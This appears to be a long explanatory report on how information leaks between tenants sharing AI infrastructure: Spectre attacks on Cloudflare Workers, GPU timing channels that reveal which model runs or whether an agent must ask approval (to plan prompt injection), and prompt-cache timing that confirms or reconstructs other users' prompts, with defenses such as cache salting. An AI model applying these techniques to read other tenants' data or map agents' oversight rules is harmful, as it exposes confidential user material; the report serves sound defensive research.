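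Cloudflare's main defense was to deny Workers an accurate clock. A Worker's clock doesn't advance while the Worker is computing, and Workers can't use parallel threads or shared memory, which a program could use to build its own clock. But a Worker can still contact another computer that keeps time. That clock may be off by a few milliseconds, while the cache timing differences are a few nanoseconds, so an attacker has to amplify those differences enormously before measuring them.

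*Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), the research paper behind Cloudflare's blog post of the same name, reports that researchers from Cloudflare and Graz University of Technology did this and read 120 bits per hour. The conditions were ideal, since the supposedly remote clock was on the same machine and nothing else was running there. The researchers also only had to read some bits that should have been off limits, not find a secret first. At that rate, an attacker who had already located a 256-bit key would need just over two hours to read it. Cloudflare thought the attack too slow to be of much practical use, partly because the company restarted the whole system at least once a week.

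The company nevertheless added a detector. This type of attack has to cause wrong predictions repeatedly, and processors have built-in counters that record them. When a Worker's numbers looked suspicious, Cloudflare moved it to its own process, where the operating system's stronger protections applied. A harmless Worker could run normally there, so false alarms did little damage. Cloudflare counted only about 20 false alarms among many thousands of Workers.

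Later research showed that an attack could be much faster and escape the detector. In work done in 2024 and early 2025 and published in August 2026, Schwarzl and colleagues read up to 12 bits per second on Cloudflare's production servers with the defenses switched on, and 99.16% of the bits were correct. That is 360 times the earlier rate. At that rate, the 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds to read, with two wrong bits on average, so an attacker would probably read it more than once. The improvement came largely from better ways to amplify the signal, which other researchers had developed for attacks on browsers.

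The researchers used the attack to read a login token from a second Worker in the same process. They owned both Workers and had put the token there themselves, and they accessed no customer data. The servers had AMD EPYC Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. Cloudflare's servers are very similar, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on another.

The researchers measured 12 bits per second at night, on a server using 10% to 25% of its processor capacity, with both Workers fixed to that machine. The opening stage of the attack failed more often when the server was busier. Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* reports that the attack remains feasible under heavy load but takes longer. The researchers also showed that an ordinary customer could get a Worker into the same process as its target, so fixing the Workers to one machine is less of a limitation.

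The detector failed for two reasons. It moved a suspicious Worker only after the Worker's run had ended, and the researchers kept a single run going for anywhere from five to more than 20 hours. Cloudflare had designed the detector assuming that runs would be short and that an attack would need many of them. The detector also measured a Worker's wrong predictions relative to its other activity. The attack communicated constantly with its remote clock, and that traffic made the ratio look normal.

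Schwarzl and colleagues call both problems fundamental limits of this kind of detection. That seems too strong for the delay, which a provider can fix by checking programs while they run. The other problem is harder to fix, because an attacker controls how much harmless activity surrounds the attack.

Cloudflare has since made three changes:

- It adopted the V8 Sandbox, which replaces many full memory addresses with short offsets that can point only within a limited region. The researchers' method needed a full address and no longer works.
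- In September 2025, it began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels regions of memory and blocks any access made without the matching key. A wrong prediction that reaches for a neighbor's data now normally meets a hardware barrier.
- It improved the detector to deal with long runs and heavy communication, and is studying whether the pattern of requests to a remote clock could itself reveal an attack.

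The hardware barrier is probably the most important of these, but it has too few keys to give each tenant its own. Processors offer up to 15 per process, and V8 uses some of these, which leaves about 12 for Cloudflare's tenants. If Cloudflare assigned them at random among thousands of tenants, an attacker would have the same key as a given victim about one time in twelve. Cloudflare therefore arranges memory so that no two nearby regions have the same key, and relies on the V8 Sandbox to keep a program from reaching memory farther away. An attacker who could run arbitrary machine code in the process might still change which keys apply.

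Schwarzl and Pedersen don't describe either protection as complete. Other Spectre variants may get around the V8 Sandbox, and V8 has not yet converted all kinds of objects to the new addresses. The remote clock can't be eliminated as long as Workers are allowed to contact outside computers, which most of them need to do.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years. This is limited reassurance, because the company's detector had missed the researchers' attack.

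Customers could limit the damage by keeping credentials out of the shared process. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss LeakLess, a design in which a separate program holds the secrets and inserts them into outgoing requests when a Worker needs them. An agent could then use a password that was never in its memory. But developers would have to mark every secret by hand, and the design wouldn't protect text that the agent has to read, such as a contract.

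## What leaks between agents on a shared GPU

A program can learn about another program's work on the same GPU by timing its own operations, much as it can on an ordinary processor. In November 2026, researchers reported using such timing to infer whether an AI agent had to ask permission before acting, without seeing its prompt or replies. NVIDIA's strictest way of dividing a GPU blocked that signal on the hardware they tested, but other researchers have found different signals that it does not block.

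The attacker in these studies has to run programs on the victim's GPU, or at least on the same server. This is possible where a provider rents out GPUs or parts of them. The legal software company might rent from such a provider if it ran its own model. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot mount these attacks.

### Ways to share a GPU

By default, NVIDIA's GPUs use time-slicing, in which programs take very short turns using the whole GPU. A small program may leave most of the GPU idle during its turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) reduces this waste by letting several processes run at once on different parts of the GPU.

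Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its A100 in 2020, divides one GPU into up to seven instances. It is the only one of the three methods that NVIDIA presents as hardware isolation between customers.

| Method | How programs run | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | One at a time, each with the whole GPU | The schedule of turns, and all the hardware from one turn to the next |
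| Concurrent processes (MPS) | Several at once | The GPU's main cache and memory |
| MIG | Several at once, each with its own compute units, section of the main cache and memory | The connection to the host, the power supply and some GPU-wide functions |

Under any of these methods, a program's data is safe only if the GPU also clears what the program leaves behind. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf read a language model's responses from data left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast working store. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) lists this attack among those that fail between MIG instances, because each instance has its own copy of the hardware involved. Clearing memory also stops this kind of leak, but it doesn't stop attacks that rely on timing.

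### What the length of a turn reveals

A time-slice has a maximum length, and a program with little to do gives up the GPU early. A neighboring program has to pause while the first one runs, so its pauses get longer or shorter with the amount of work the first program has. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) showed that these pauses form recognizable patterns. The pauses don't depend on the two programs competing for a cache or for memory, so defenses that divide up those resources without changing how programs take turns have little effect.

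The researchers first identified which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbor was training. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications, averaged 94.40% across three GPU models. They also identified which of 200 websites a neighbor's browser was displaying. Their first guess was right 92.11% of the time with ordinary time-slicing and 93.56% with MPS, which runs processes concurrently, so concurrency gave no protection. None of the victims was an agent or a language model.

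Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With one to three extra programs running, the average F1 score was 85.87% when the attacker had trained with the same number of extra programs, and 67.67% when the number differed from training. In the worst case the score was about 50%, though random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time.

Giving every program turns of equal length would hide how much work each one has, but the GPU would sit idle whenever a program finished early. Detecting the attack is harder, because existing detectors are built to flag unusual pressure on shared hardware and this attack causes very little. NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are difficult to remove entirely without a significant loss of performance. It advised customers with highly sensitive work to use MIG or its confidential computing feature, so that untrusted programs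 don't share a GPU with theirs.

### Models whose work depends on the text

In a conventional language model, every token passes through the same calculations. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in a layer and uses six for any one token, which cuts the computation by 85% (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *MoEcho*). Many recent models use this design because it makes a large model much cheaper to run.

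In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts run. Ding and colleagues recorded the experts that DeepSeek-V2 Lite used for prompts about different illnesses. Workloads differed significantly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer. Someone who could see the workloads would learn roughly what a prompt was about, and more easily when the possible topics were less alike.

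The model's expert choices are internal, so an attacker needs some physical trace of them. Some software runs the selected experts one after another. If a prompt's tokens all go to the same few experts, the GPU runs fewer experts than if the tokens were spread over many, and it may finish sooner.

Ding and colleagues used traces of this kind to infer the patient details in synthetic health-related prompts, succeeding 99.8% of the time on a GPU. They also recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's responses. The 99.8% figure is for prompts built on a template that the attacker had trained on, and accuracy fell sharply with unstructured prompts. The attacker also had access to the GPU's performance counters, which record how hard its parts are working. According to Kim and colleagues, NVIDIA has restricted these counters to privileged users since an earlier attack, so an ordinary tenant shouldn't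 have access to them.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) examines how much of a text someone could recover from the expert choices. The paper does not cover how to obtain those choices from physical measurements, and it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. It recommends that operators treat records of expert choices as sensitive data.

An agent's private instructions can leak in the same way even if the attacker knows the text that the model is processing. How a model processes each token depends on everything earlier in the prompt, so the same sentence can go to different experts when it follows different instructions.

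### Inferring whether an agent must ask first

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent's approval rule, which determines whether the agent must ask the user before it deletes a file or sends data outside the company. The operator often sets this rule in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every task. An attacker planning a prompt injection would want to know which agents will act without asking.

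The experiment used two versions of the rule, one requiring the agent to ask first and one letting it act first. Both had the same number of tokens and used the same action words in opposite roles. The model processed and stored the rule before the measurements began, so during them the GPU worked only on the task text, which was identical under both rules. A second program on the same GPU measured how long its own work took. It sent no requests to the agent, shared no prompt cache with it and used no performance counters.

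The attacker first ran the same model on the same GPU with each rule in turn and recorded the typical delays for every task. It then measured the delays of an agent whose rule it didn't know and chose the rule whose recorded delays were closer to the agent's. In the first of three experiments, tasks under the ask-first rule finished about 83 milliseconds sooner on average. For all 24 tasks in that experiment, the rule that activated more distinct experts was also slower. This correlation supports the explanation that the choice of experts caused the delay, but doesn't prove it.

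A classifier with many adjustable parts can appear to work because its designers tuned it after seeing the answers. To rule this out in their largest experiment, the researchers fixed the method of analysis, the main measure and the threshold for success before collecting any data. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of these choices so that any later change would be detectable. They committed to their predictions before checking which rule had been active. They didn't count the first experiment as blinded evidence, because its answers could in principle have been worked out from a number stored with the code.

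The largest experiment used 120 scenarios involving deletion, disclosure, production systems, networks, credentials and permissions. Each scenario had five variants, including one in which the user had approved the action and one in which the user had withdrawn approval. In the main test, which covered the variant without approval, the attacker identified the rule with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for the two rules) of 94.17%, compared with 50% for guessing. The observer's advantage, a common measure for comparing such results, is how much more often the observer says "yes" when the answer is yes than when it is no. It was 0.88 here, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty.

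The agent made the same decision under both rules in 170 of the 600 tasks. For instance, it might ask for approval either way because the user had withdrawn permission. The attacker was still right 88.82% of the time on these tasks, an advantage of 0.78, compared with 91.98% on tasks where the decisions differed. The timing must therefore have revealed more about the instructions than the decision did.

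These results depend on conditions that favor the attacker:

- The attacker knew the wording of both possible rules. This is plausible where an agent framework publishes its approval settings.
- It knew the exact text of each task, the order of the requests and which pairs of requests came from the same agent configuration.
- The agent handled one request at a time, and no third program was using the GPU.
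- All three experiments used one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on software that runs each selected expert separately.

The second condition probably rules out attacks on most confidential work. An attacker can't record typical delays for a contract it has never seen, so the law firm's agent would be a poor target compared with an agent that repeats a published workflow every night.

The last condition excludes much of the software that providers use to serve models, because faster serving software often combines the selected experts into a fixed sequence of operations. Fu and colleagues found that one such configuration of vLLM, a widely used program, launched the same 216 operations in each of 360 steps. This suggests the attack would fail there but doesn't establish it, because they examined vLLM while the model was writing its answer, whereas their attack measured the model reading the task.

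The attack also slowed the agent. In the largest experiment, the median request time rose from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the researchers measured less often, the median fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy in that comparison dropped to 62.50%. An operator could easily notice a threefold slowdown, but a harmless heavy workload on the same GPU could also cause one.

The rule mattered in Fu and colleagues' second experiment, where the agent followed it in 94 of 96 consequential actions. The researchers did not test whether knowing the rule makes an agent easier to manipulate.

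### Padding, and enforcing the rule elsewhere

If running time varies with the experts chosen, one remedy is to pad each request with dummy work until all requests look the same. Fu and colleagues tested padding only in a simulation, using a separate programmable chip to reproduce summaries of a model's expert choices. They then tried to identify the rule behind those choices from the chip's power use. When they averaged five requests, they were right 87.50% of the time without padding and 52.78% with it. Padding slightly more than doubled the chip's active computing time. Nobody has shown that it would work as well, or add as much computing time, against the timing attack on a GPU.

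*CipherGenome* (2026), a study of a different kind of model, suggests that the resources padding requires can vary a good deal. It describes a system for analyzing genetic sequences in which a coordinating computer needs the number of tokens each expert receives. Using those counts alone, a classifier correctly identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence belonged to 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Full padding removed the leak but required 2.71 times the resources. Partial padding reduced the classifier's accuracy to 25.0% while sending slightly less data than the unpadded system.

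Fu and colleagues' other defense took the rule out of the prompt. The model always proposed the action, and a separate trusted program then applied the rule and either carried out the action or asked the user. The model received the same text under both rules, so its work no longer depended on which one was active. The attacker gave no answer when it found too little signal. With those cases counted as errors, its accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.50%. When it did answer, it was right 47.37% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Every final decision was still correct.

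Using a separate program is probably the better defense where it is practical, because it removes the secret from the GPU instead of trying to disguise it. The program can also block an action, whereas a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. But in this experiment, the program received reliable labels showing what kind of operation each task involved and whether the user had authorized it. A general-purpose agent would have to work these out. Permission to upload files to a storage service, for example, doesn't show that a particular upload serves the user's purpose. The researchers also checked only the model's work on the GPU for leaks, not the separate program.

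### What crosses a MIG boundary

Fu and colleagues ran the same timing program in a second MIG instance on the agent's GPU, and it detected no activity. Programs in different instances don't take turns, so there are no pauses to measure. The result agrees with NVIDIA's advice to Kim and colleagues. But MIG doesn't protect the victim if the provider lets an untrusted program run inside the victim's own instance, as in the successful attacks.

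The GPU in that test was an A100, which has the first version of MIG. Gu and colleagues studied the second version on NVIDIA's newer H100 and H200. They found that a memory barrier in one instance slightly delayed some memory reads in the others, even though each instance has its own section of the main cache. Processors use memory barriers to keep reads and writes in the right order. On these GPUs, starting any piece of work also triggers a barrier, and language models start many pieces of work. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, started about 19,000 during a single request.

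The timing pattern of those starts differs from model to model. The researchers could identify from another instance which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with an F1 score of 94.28%. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they also determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. They did not recover any text, but a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary. If a service sends different kinds of questions to different models, knowing which model is running also gives an observer a clue about the question.

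These measurements apply when the model handles one request at a time. If a server processes several requests together, an attacker may see a set of answer lengths but can't reliably tell which length belongs to which user. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent a fraction of a GPU are the most likely to process requests one at a time. That seems reasonable for a small company's private agent, but less so for a busy service.

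The side-channel attack failed on the A100 and the similar A30 because starting work on those GPUs doesn't trigger a barrier. Fu and colleagues' finding of no leak on an A100 is therefore weak evidence about later GPUs, because the two versions of MIG behave differently. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly, which weakens the signal, but gave no details of any fix for the H100 and H200. Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the driver they needed.

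NVIDIA's GH200, which closely joins a processor and a GPU, counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that all the MIG instances share one set of counters and one piece of driver software that carries out the moves. When a neighbor keeps the driver busy, the moves take longer.

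The researchers used these delays to tell 20 language models apart with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. That second test relied on the burst of activity as a model loads, which a server whose model is already loaded wouldn't produce. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they used only 20 prompts.

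NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and because untrusted customers don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, and many companies wouldn't mind a neighbor learning which public model they use. It would still matter to a company that keeps its choice of model confidential.

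Researchers have also deliberately sent messages between MIG instances. This is called a covert channel, and it requires a cooperating program on the victim's side, such as one a thief has already installed. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Fu and colleagues had one program vary the GPU's power use while another, in a different instance, read the power meter for the whole board and recovered all 25,920 bits. The 2024 paper *Veiled Pathways* had already reported such channels in parts of the GPU that MIG doesn't divide. A covert channel shows that two instances are still physically connected, but not that an agent doing ordinary work would reveal anything through that connection.

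Based on these results, MIG protects well against a neighbor that reads leftover data or times the GPU's turns, but it doesn't reliably hide how active an agent is, which model it uses or how long its answers are. The protection also depends on the GPU generation, so knowing that a provider uses MIG isn't enough to judge the risk.

### Separate GPUs in one server

Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids sharing the parts that MIG instances have in common. Fu and colleagues detected no activity when they ran their timing program on a second GPU in the agent's server. Even when they gave the program the exact times of the agent's requests, it was right only 43.75% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

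Their program measured turns on its own GPU, but information can also leak between separate GPUs in a server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak through the server's main memory, where some operators keep the part of a model's data that doesn't fit on the GPU. When two GPUs reach that memory through the same controller, heavy use by one delays the other.

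The delay lasts as long as the model is writing, so a longer delay means a longer answer. In tests on five models, Song and colleagues could rank a neighbor's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, they could also often tell whether it had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. A refusal suggests that the neighbor asked for something the model's rules forbid.

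The complete attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started model servers, because the attacker often couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began. It also needed a victim that moved data to main memory continuously. A common production setup, vLLM with a storage program called LMCache, moved its data in short bursts and leaked nothing the researchers could detect.

The direct links between GPUs can leak too. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a covert channel of about 70,000 bits per second over NVLink, with tests on a local server and on a rented Google machine with eight GPUs. Its side-channel attacks took place inside a single virtual machine, so they matter mainly to a company that runs several clients' agents on one rented machine, and much less to unrelated customers in separate virtual machines.

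Song and colleagues tested two defenses against the leak through main memory. Assigning tenants to GPUs that use different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal, leaving a change of less than a billionth of a second in the attacker's delay. Where tenants must share a controller, the operator can make the model's memory use look uniform. With this defense, the attacker did no better than guessing.

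## What shared prompt caches reveal

A shared prompt cache, unlike a shared GPU, can leak information to anyone who can send prompts to the model. A customer who finds that the service has already cached a text learns that someone within the same cache boundary sent it recently. Researchers have confirmed known texts this way on several commercial services. Recovering unknown text is far harder. The strongest demonstration on a commercial service recovered eight words, each from a list of four candidates.

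The main model providers now keep different organizations' prompt caches separate. Researchers still find shared caches, mostly where an intermediary company sends all its customers' prompts through one account.

### Why a repeated text gets a faster reply

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything. The key-value states it computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same thousand tokens, the states for those tokens are identical, and a server that saved them from the first prompt can reuse them for the second. A change near the beginning alters every later state, so the server can't reuse anything from that point on.

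*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time caching saves for a small language model on an A100 GPU. Computing the states for one token takes about 0.045 milliseconds, and loading stored ones takes less than a hundredth of that. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the difference is more than a fifth of a second. All of that time falls before the first word of the reply, so a requester can measure it by timing how long that word takes to arrive.

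*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how serving programs find a match. They cut each prompt into blocks of equal length and compute a label for every block from its tokens and the previous block's label:

label(*n*) = *H*(label(*n* − 1), block *n*)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short and practically unique code. Because each label depends on the one before it, two labels agree only if the prompts are identical up to that point. The server reuses stored blocks from the beginning of the prompt until the first mismatch. Nothing in the formula identifies the customer, so a match counts no matter who sent the earlier text. (Cache salting changes this by adding a value for each tenant.)

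Many services also report how many tokens they reused, because they charge less for those tokens. The observer can then use this count instead of timing responses, and it can be a much better signal. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyzed 380 response times from their own tests and found that the times separated matches from misses barely better than chance.

A match shows that somebody inside the boundary sent the text recently enough that the entry hadn't expired, but not who sent it. The observer's own request also stores the text, so a second attempt may match the observer's copy. This makes it hard to repeat a doubtful measurement.

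### Confirming a text and reconstructing one

Suppose a company has a copy of a draft contract and suspects that a law firm is reviewing it for a competitor. If the company and the firm share a cache, the company can find out whether the draft is in the cache, but nothing more. To do this, it needs the exact text from the first token onward, including any instructions that the firm's agent puts before the draft.

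To reconstruct a prompt, an observer starts from an opening they know and tries to extend it. This is conceivable because the observer can confirm one piece before guessing the next. With four possible words at each of eight positions, there are 65,536 possible sequences, but an observer who can check one position at a time needs at most 32 guesses.

A partial prompt usually has thousands of possible continuations, and one wrong choice makes every later guess useless. The observer's guesses also leave cache entries that can look like the victim's. Many prompts fall between these two cases, such as a form with public wording and a few blanks that contain the secret.

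### The first attacks

Song, Pang and colleagues tried to recover the secret system prompts of a chatbot they had built. The chatbot ran on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and they attacked it from the same local network. By repeating each measurement ten times, they detected 99% of single-token matches, with false alarms in 0.3% of the other cases. They reported recovering tokens with 89% accuracy, using an average of about 111 requests per token.

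However, they recovered only the openings of most prompts. Even for the 100 most successful of 200 prompts, they recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average and 81 at most. The attacker also had a large collection of similar prompts to learn likely continuations from. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* judges an early version of this attack unlikely to threaten real services, partly because it involved no internet delays. The paper also reports preliminary attempts on commercial services, which could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

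Song, Pang and colleagues had more practical success confirming whole documents. They built an application that summarized documents using DeepSeek's commercial service. All of its users shared one DeepSeek account, as is common. An ordinary user then tried to tell which of 200 known documents another user had submitted. The documents were about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, so the delays were easy to tell apart. Accuracy averaged 89% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, an advantage of roughly 0.8.

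The attacker in that test didn't need to know the application's instructions, because the application put the same instructions before every user's documents. DeepSeek keeps each account's cache separate, but the attacker and the victim shared an account, as the legal software company's clients do.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that used the order of replies instead of their timing. SGLang could be set to serve waiting requests first if they matched more stored text, so the order of the replies showed which of the attacker's guesses had matched. The researchers ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single A100 GPU.

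The attack's reported success rate averaged 95% with no prior knowledge, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template around it, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. These figures count partial recovery as success. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions, but only 56 of 180 commercial marketplace prompts, which had less predictable wording. It needed about 1,500 to 4,800 requests per prompt on average, depending on the prompt type.

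The attack could take far fewer requests if the attacker knows the template. For one health template, the researchers needed 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height. This is probably the most worrying result for agents that process standard forms.

However, the researchers measured these costs with only one simulated user on the server. In another test, they recovered shorter parts of prompts as the number of simulated users rose above 200, because the GPU had less memory left for stored text. Those 200 users together sent fewer than one request per second, so a busy commercial service may be considerably harder to attack.

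### Caches that reuse whole answers

The caches described so far require identical text. A semantic cache stores complete answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one. This saves even more computation, because the model doesn't have to run at all. A match takes milliseconds and a miss can take several seconds, so a user can easily tell which occurred. If users share the cache, one may also receive an answer the model wrote for another.

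With a semantic cache, the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words. Song, Pang and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with simulated users who asked for help with a meeting about a named patient's illness. The attacker tried to learn whether a particular person was linked to a particular condition, and found 81.4% of the true cases with one attempt and 95.4% with five.

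The average false-alarm rate with five attempts was 5.6%, but this includes requests on unrelated subjects, which are easy to rule out. When the victim had asked about the right person but a different illness, the attacker was wrong 15.2% of the time. The advantage in that harder comparison was still 0.80, which is enough to do harm even though the attacker can't be sure of a diagnosis.

In August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all offered semantic caching on their AI platforms. It suits applications that answer the same questions repeatedly, such as help desks, better than agents whose prompts grow at every step. Fewer agents are therefore likely to depend on it, although those that handle customer questions may well do so.

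### Testing commercial services

The audit tested 17 commercial services in September and early October 2024. The researchers sent meaningless strings of letters from one account, then measured whether another account got faster replies to text with the same opening. They set the threshold so that chance would produce a positive result less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight services and cache sharing between unrelated customers at seven.

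The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft, but at those two companies the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a document index can compare passages. OpenAI fixed this before the audit became public. OpenAI's chat model shared cache entries only within an organization, as documented, and so did Anthropic's.

The count of eight providers is a minimum because timing tests can miss caching. DeepSeek also cached prompts and reported the matches in its replies, but the researchers could not detect any difference in timing. They also found that the timing test became less reliable as prompts got shorter and was close to chance for very short ones. A brief question to a chatbot is therefore much harder to confirm by timing than an agent's long prompt.

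Fireworks, one of the seven, appears to have stopped sharing caches between accounts after the audit. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no such sharing at any of them when customers used the provider directly.

### Gateways that pool customers

Fahey did find sharing at all three when the same kinds of requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many providers' models through one account. OpenRouter checks each customer's identity, then normally forwards the request under its own credentials. The provider therefore treats different customers' requests as coming from one organization and lets them match each other in the cache.

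In tests through OpenRouter, every cross-account request to Groq matched text from the other account. Fireworks showed a clear difference in timing. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the requests matched, possibly because OpenAI keeps cache entries on individual machines and a request may reach a machine without the text. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied a separate provider credential. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

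Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways, each with two customers, and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the gateways tied a customer to a particular provider credential by default. When the two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's text through every gateway and at both providers.

Gateways can also drop a customer's identity before a request reaches the provider. In one gateway, the code for one provider passed on a separate identifier for each customer, but the code for another provider did not. When requests went through two gateways, the second could replace the identifier that the first had added. Knowing which gateway a company uses therefore isn't enough to tell whether its customers share a cache.

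The researchers then tested OpenRouter's most popular proprietary chat models, chosen from its rankings for one week in July and August 2026. Of 28 models, 12 let one account detect another's text on at least one route, and one did not on the route they tested. Eleven gave no clear result, and the researchers did not test the other four. The 12 models accounted for about a third of the text that OpenRouter handled for all 28. How much of that text was exposed is unknown, because the researchers used one pair of accounts and could not see how OpenRouter routed other customers' requests. But OpenRouter reports 10 million users, so even a modest share would affect many people.

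The researchers owned both accounts and searched only for random text they had written. On another commercial gateway, they also recovered all eight words of an eight-word sequence. They already knew the text before it and the four candidates for each word. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them in a control run without the victim's text.

Success there depended on a route that reported reuse token by token and kept sending requests to the same place. When the researchers tried eight candidates per position, one request in each of two runs failed to find the known opening, and they stopped without a result. They calculate that recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests under the same procedure. Confirming a known text through a gateway is a practical risk today, but the researchers say they found no stable commercial setting for recovering arbitrary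 text, so that attack remains unproven.

### The boundaries that providers offer

A gateway can't always solve the problem by giving each customer a separate cache. The providers' documentation, including the Anthropic and Google pages that Sun and colleagues recorded in August 2026, gives these boundaries:

| Service | Whose text can match | Limits and options |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The same organization's | Customers can't create extra organizations themselves, but can attach separate keys to requests |
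| Microsoft Azure | The same subscription's | Customers can't turn caching off |
| Anthropic, used directly | The same workspace's | At most 100 workspaces per organization |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | The same organization's | Workspaces don't divide the cache |
| Google Gemini | The same project's | Tests through gateways found no matches between customers |

The legal software company has two hundred clients, so even if it assigned every Anthropic workspace to a client, half the clients would still have to share. Sun and colleagues point out that any gateway with more customers than boundaries has this problem, however carefully it is run.

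The separate keys avoid the limit on numbers, but OpenAI says they are mainly for separate accounting. Sun and colleagues consider the keys weaker than an organization boundary because OpenAI doesn't promise that they control access. Customers using OpenAI's newer models can also keep a request out of the cache, which may be worth the cost for a particularly sensitive document.

The time a text remains detectable also varies. On OpenAI's newer models, a cache entry can be reused for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the customer pays for it. Microsoft removes entries within an hour of their last use under one policy and keeps them for up to 24 hours under another, which is the default for its newest models.

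### What an agent's prompt exposes

Agents are more exposed than chatbots because their prompts are long and much of the text is predictable. According to OpenAI's documentation, its models read OpenAI's own hidden instructions first, then the tool descriptions, the developer's instructions, and finally the conversation, including the results of tool calls. Private material generally comes after a long opening that is the same for every user of the agent.

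The opening of an agent's prompt often isn't secret. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published prompts from three programming agents, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an outsider could reproduce exactly. In 15 of them, nothing varied between users, and in the other two the first variable detail, such as a folder name, came after 98% of the text. Many services cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. That minimum keeps most short chatbot questions out of the cache, but an agent's standard instructions exceed it before the private part begins.

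When developers keep their instructions secret, a competitor with a leaked copy could learn from a cache match whether the copy is genuine and whether somebody is using it.

An observer who has a copy of a document can confirm that an agent retrieved it if the observer can also reproduce everything before it in the prompt. Placing the user's question first gives some protection, since the observer would have to guess the question word for word. But OpenAI advises developers to put shared reference material near the beginning and details that vary between users at the end, because this allows more reuse. That order costs the least, but it also makes documents easiest for an observer inside the boundary to confirm.

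The cache also holds an agent's own history. On OpenAI's newer models, each step that reuses this history keeps it cached for at least another 30 minutes. A contract that the law firm's agent opens at 9 a.m. could remain detectable all day if the agent keeps working on it.

Those newer models look for matches only at certain points, by default mostly the ends of messages. This should make gradual reconstruction much harder, because an attacker has to guess a whole message correctly before seeing any result. It doesn't prevent them from confirming a complete message they already have.

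Sun and colleagues add that a match reveals more when fewer customers share the cache. If two hundred law firms use the legal software company's account, a rival that finds its draft contract in the cache learns only that one of the other firms has it. If only three firms use the account, the rival knows that the firm is one of two others.

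## Why hiding cache hits fails and separating caches works

A rival can find another agent's draft contract in a shared prompt cache because the server matches text regardless of who sent it. To prevent this, a provider can restrict whose text may match, delay fast replies so that a match looks like a miss, or watch for suspicious requests and act on them. Giving every tenant a separate cache is the simplest remedy, but the server then has to process the same text again for each tenant. Researchers have built several systems that try to keep some of the sharing without the leak. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) showed that delaying fast replies doesn't stop the leak, because the time a match saves also speeds up other requests. It also proved a limit on how much tenants can gain from sharing if the provider keeps the leakage small.

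### Separate caches

A server can keep tenants' cache entries apart without using separate machines. With cache salting, it includes a value for each tenant, the salt, when it computes the label of a prompt's first block:

label(1) = *H*(salt, block 1)

The labels are chained, so the salt changes all of them. Two tenants who send identical text never match each other's cache entries, but each can still match its own.

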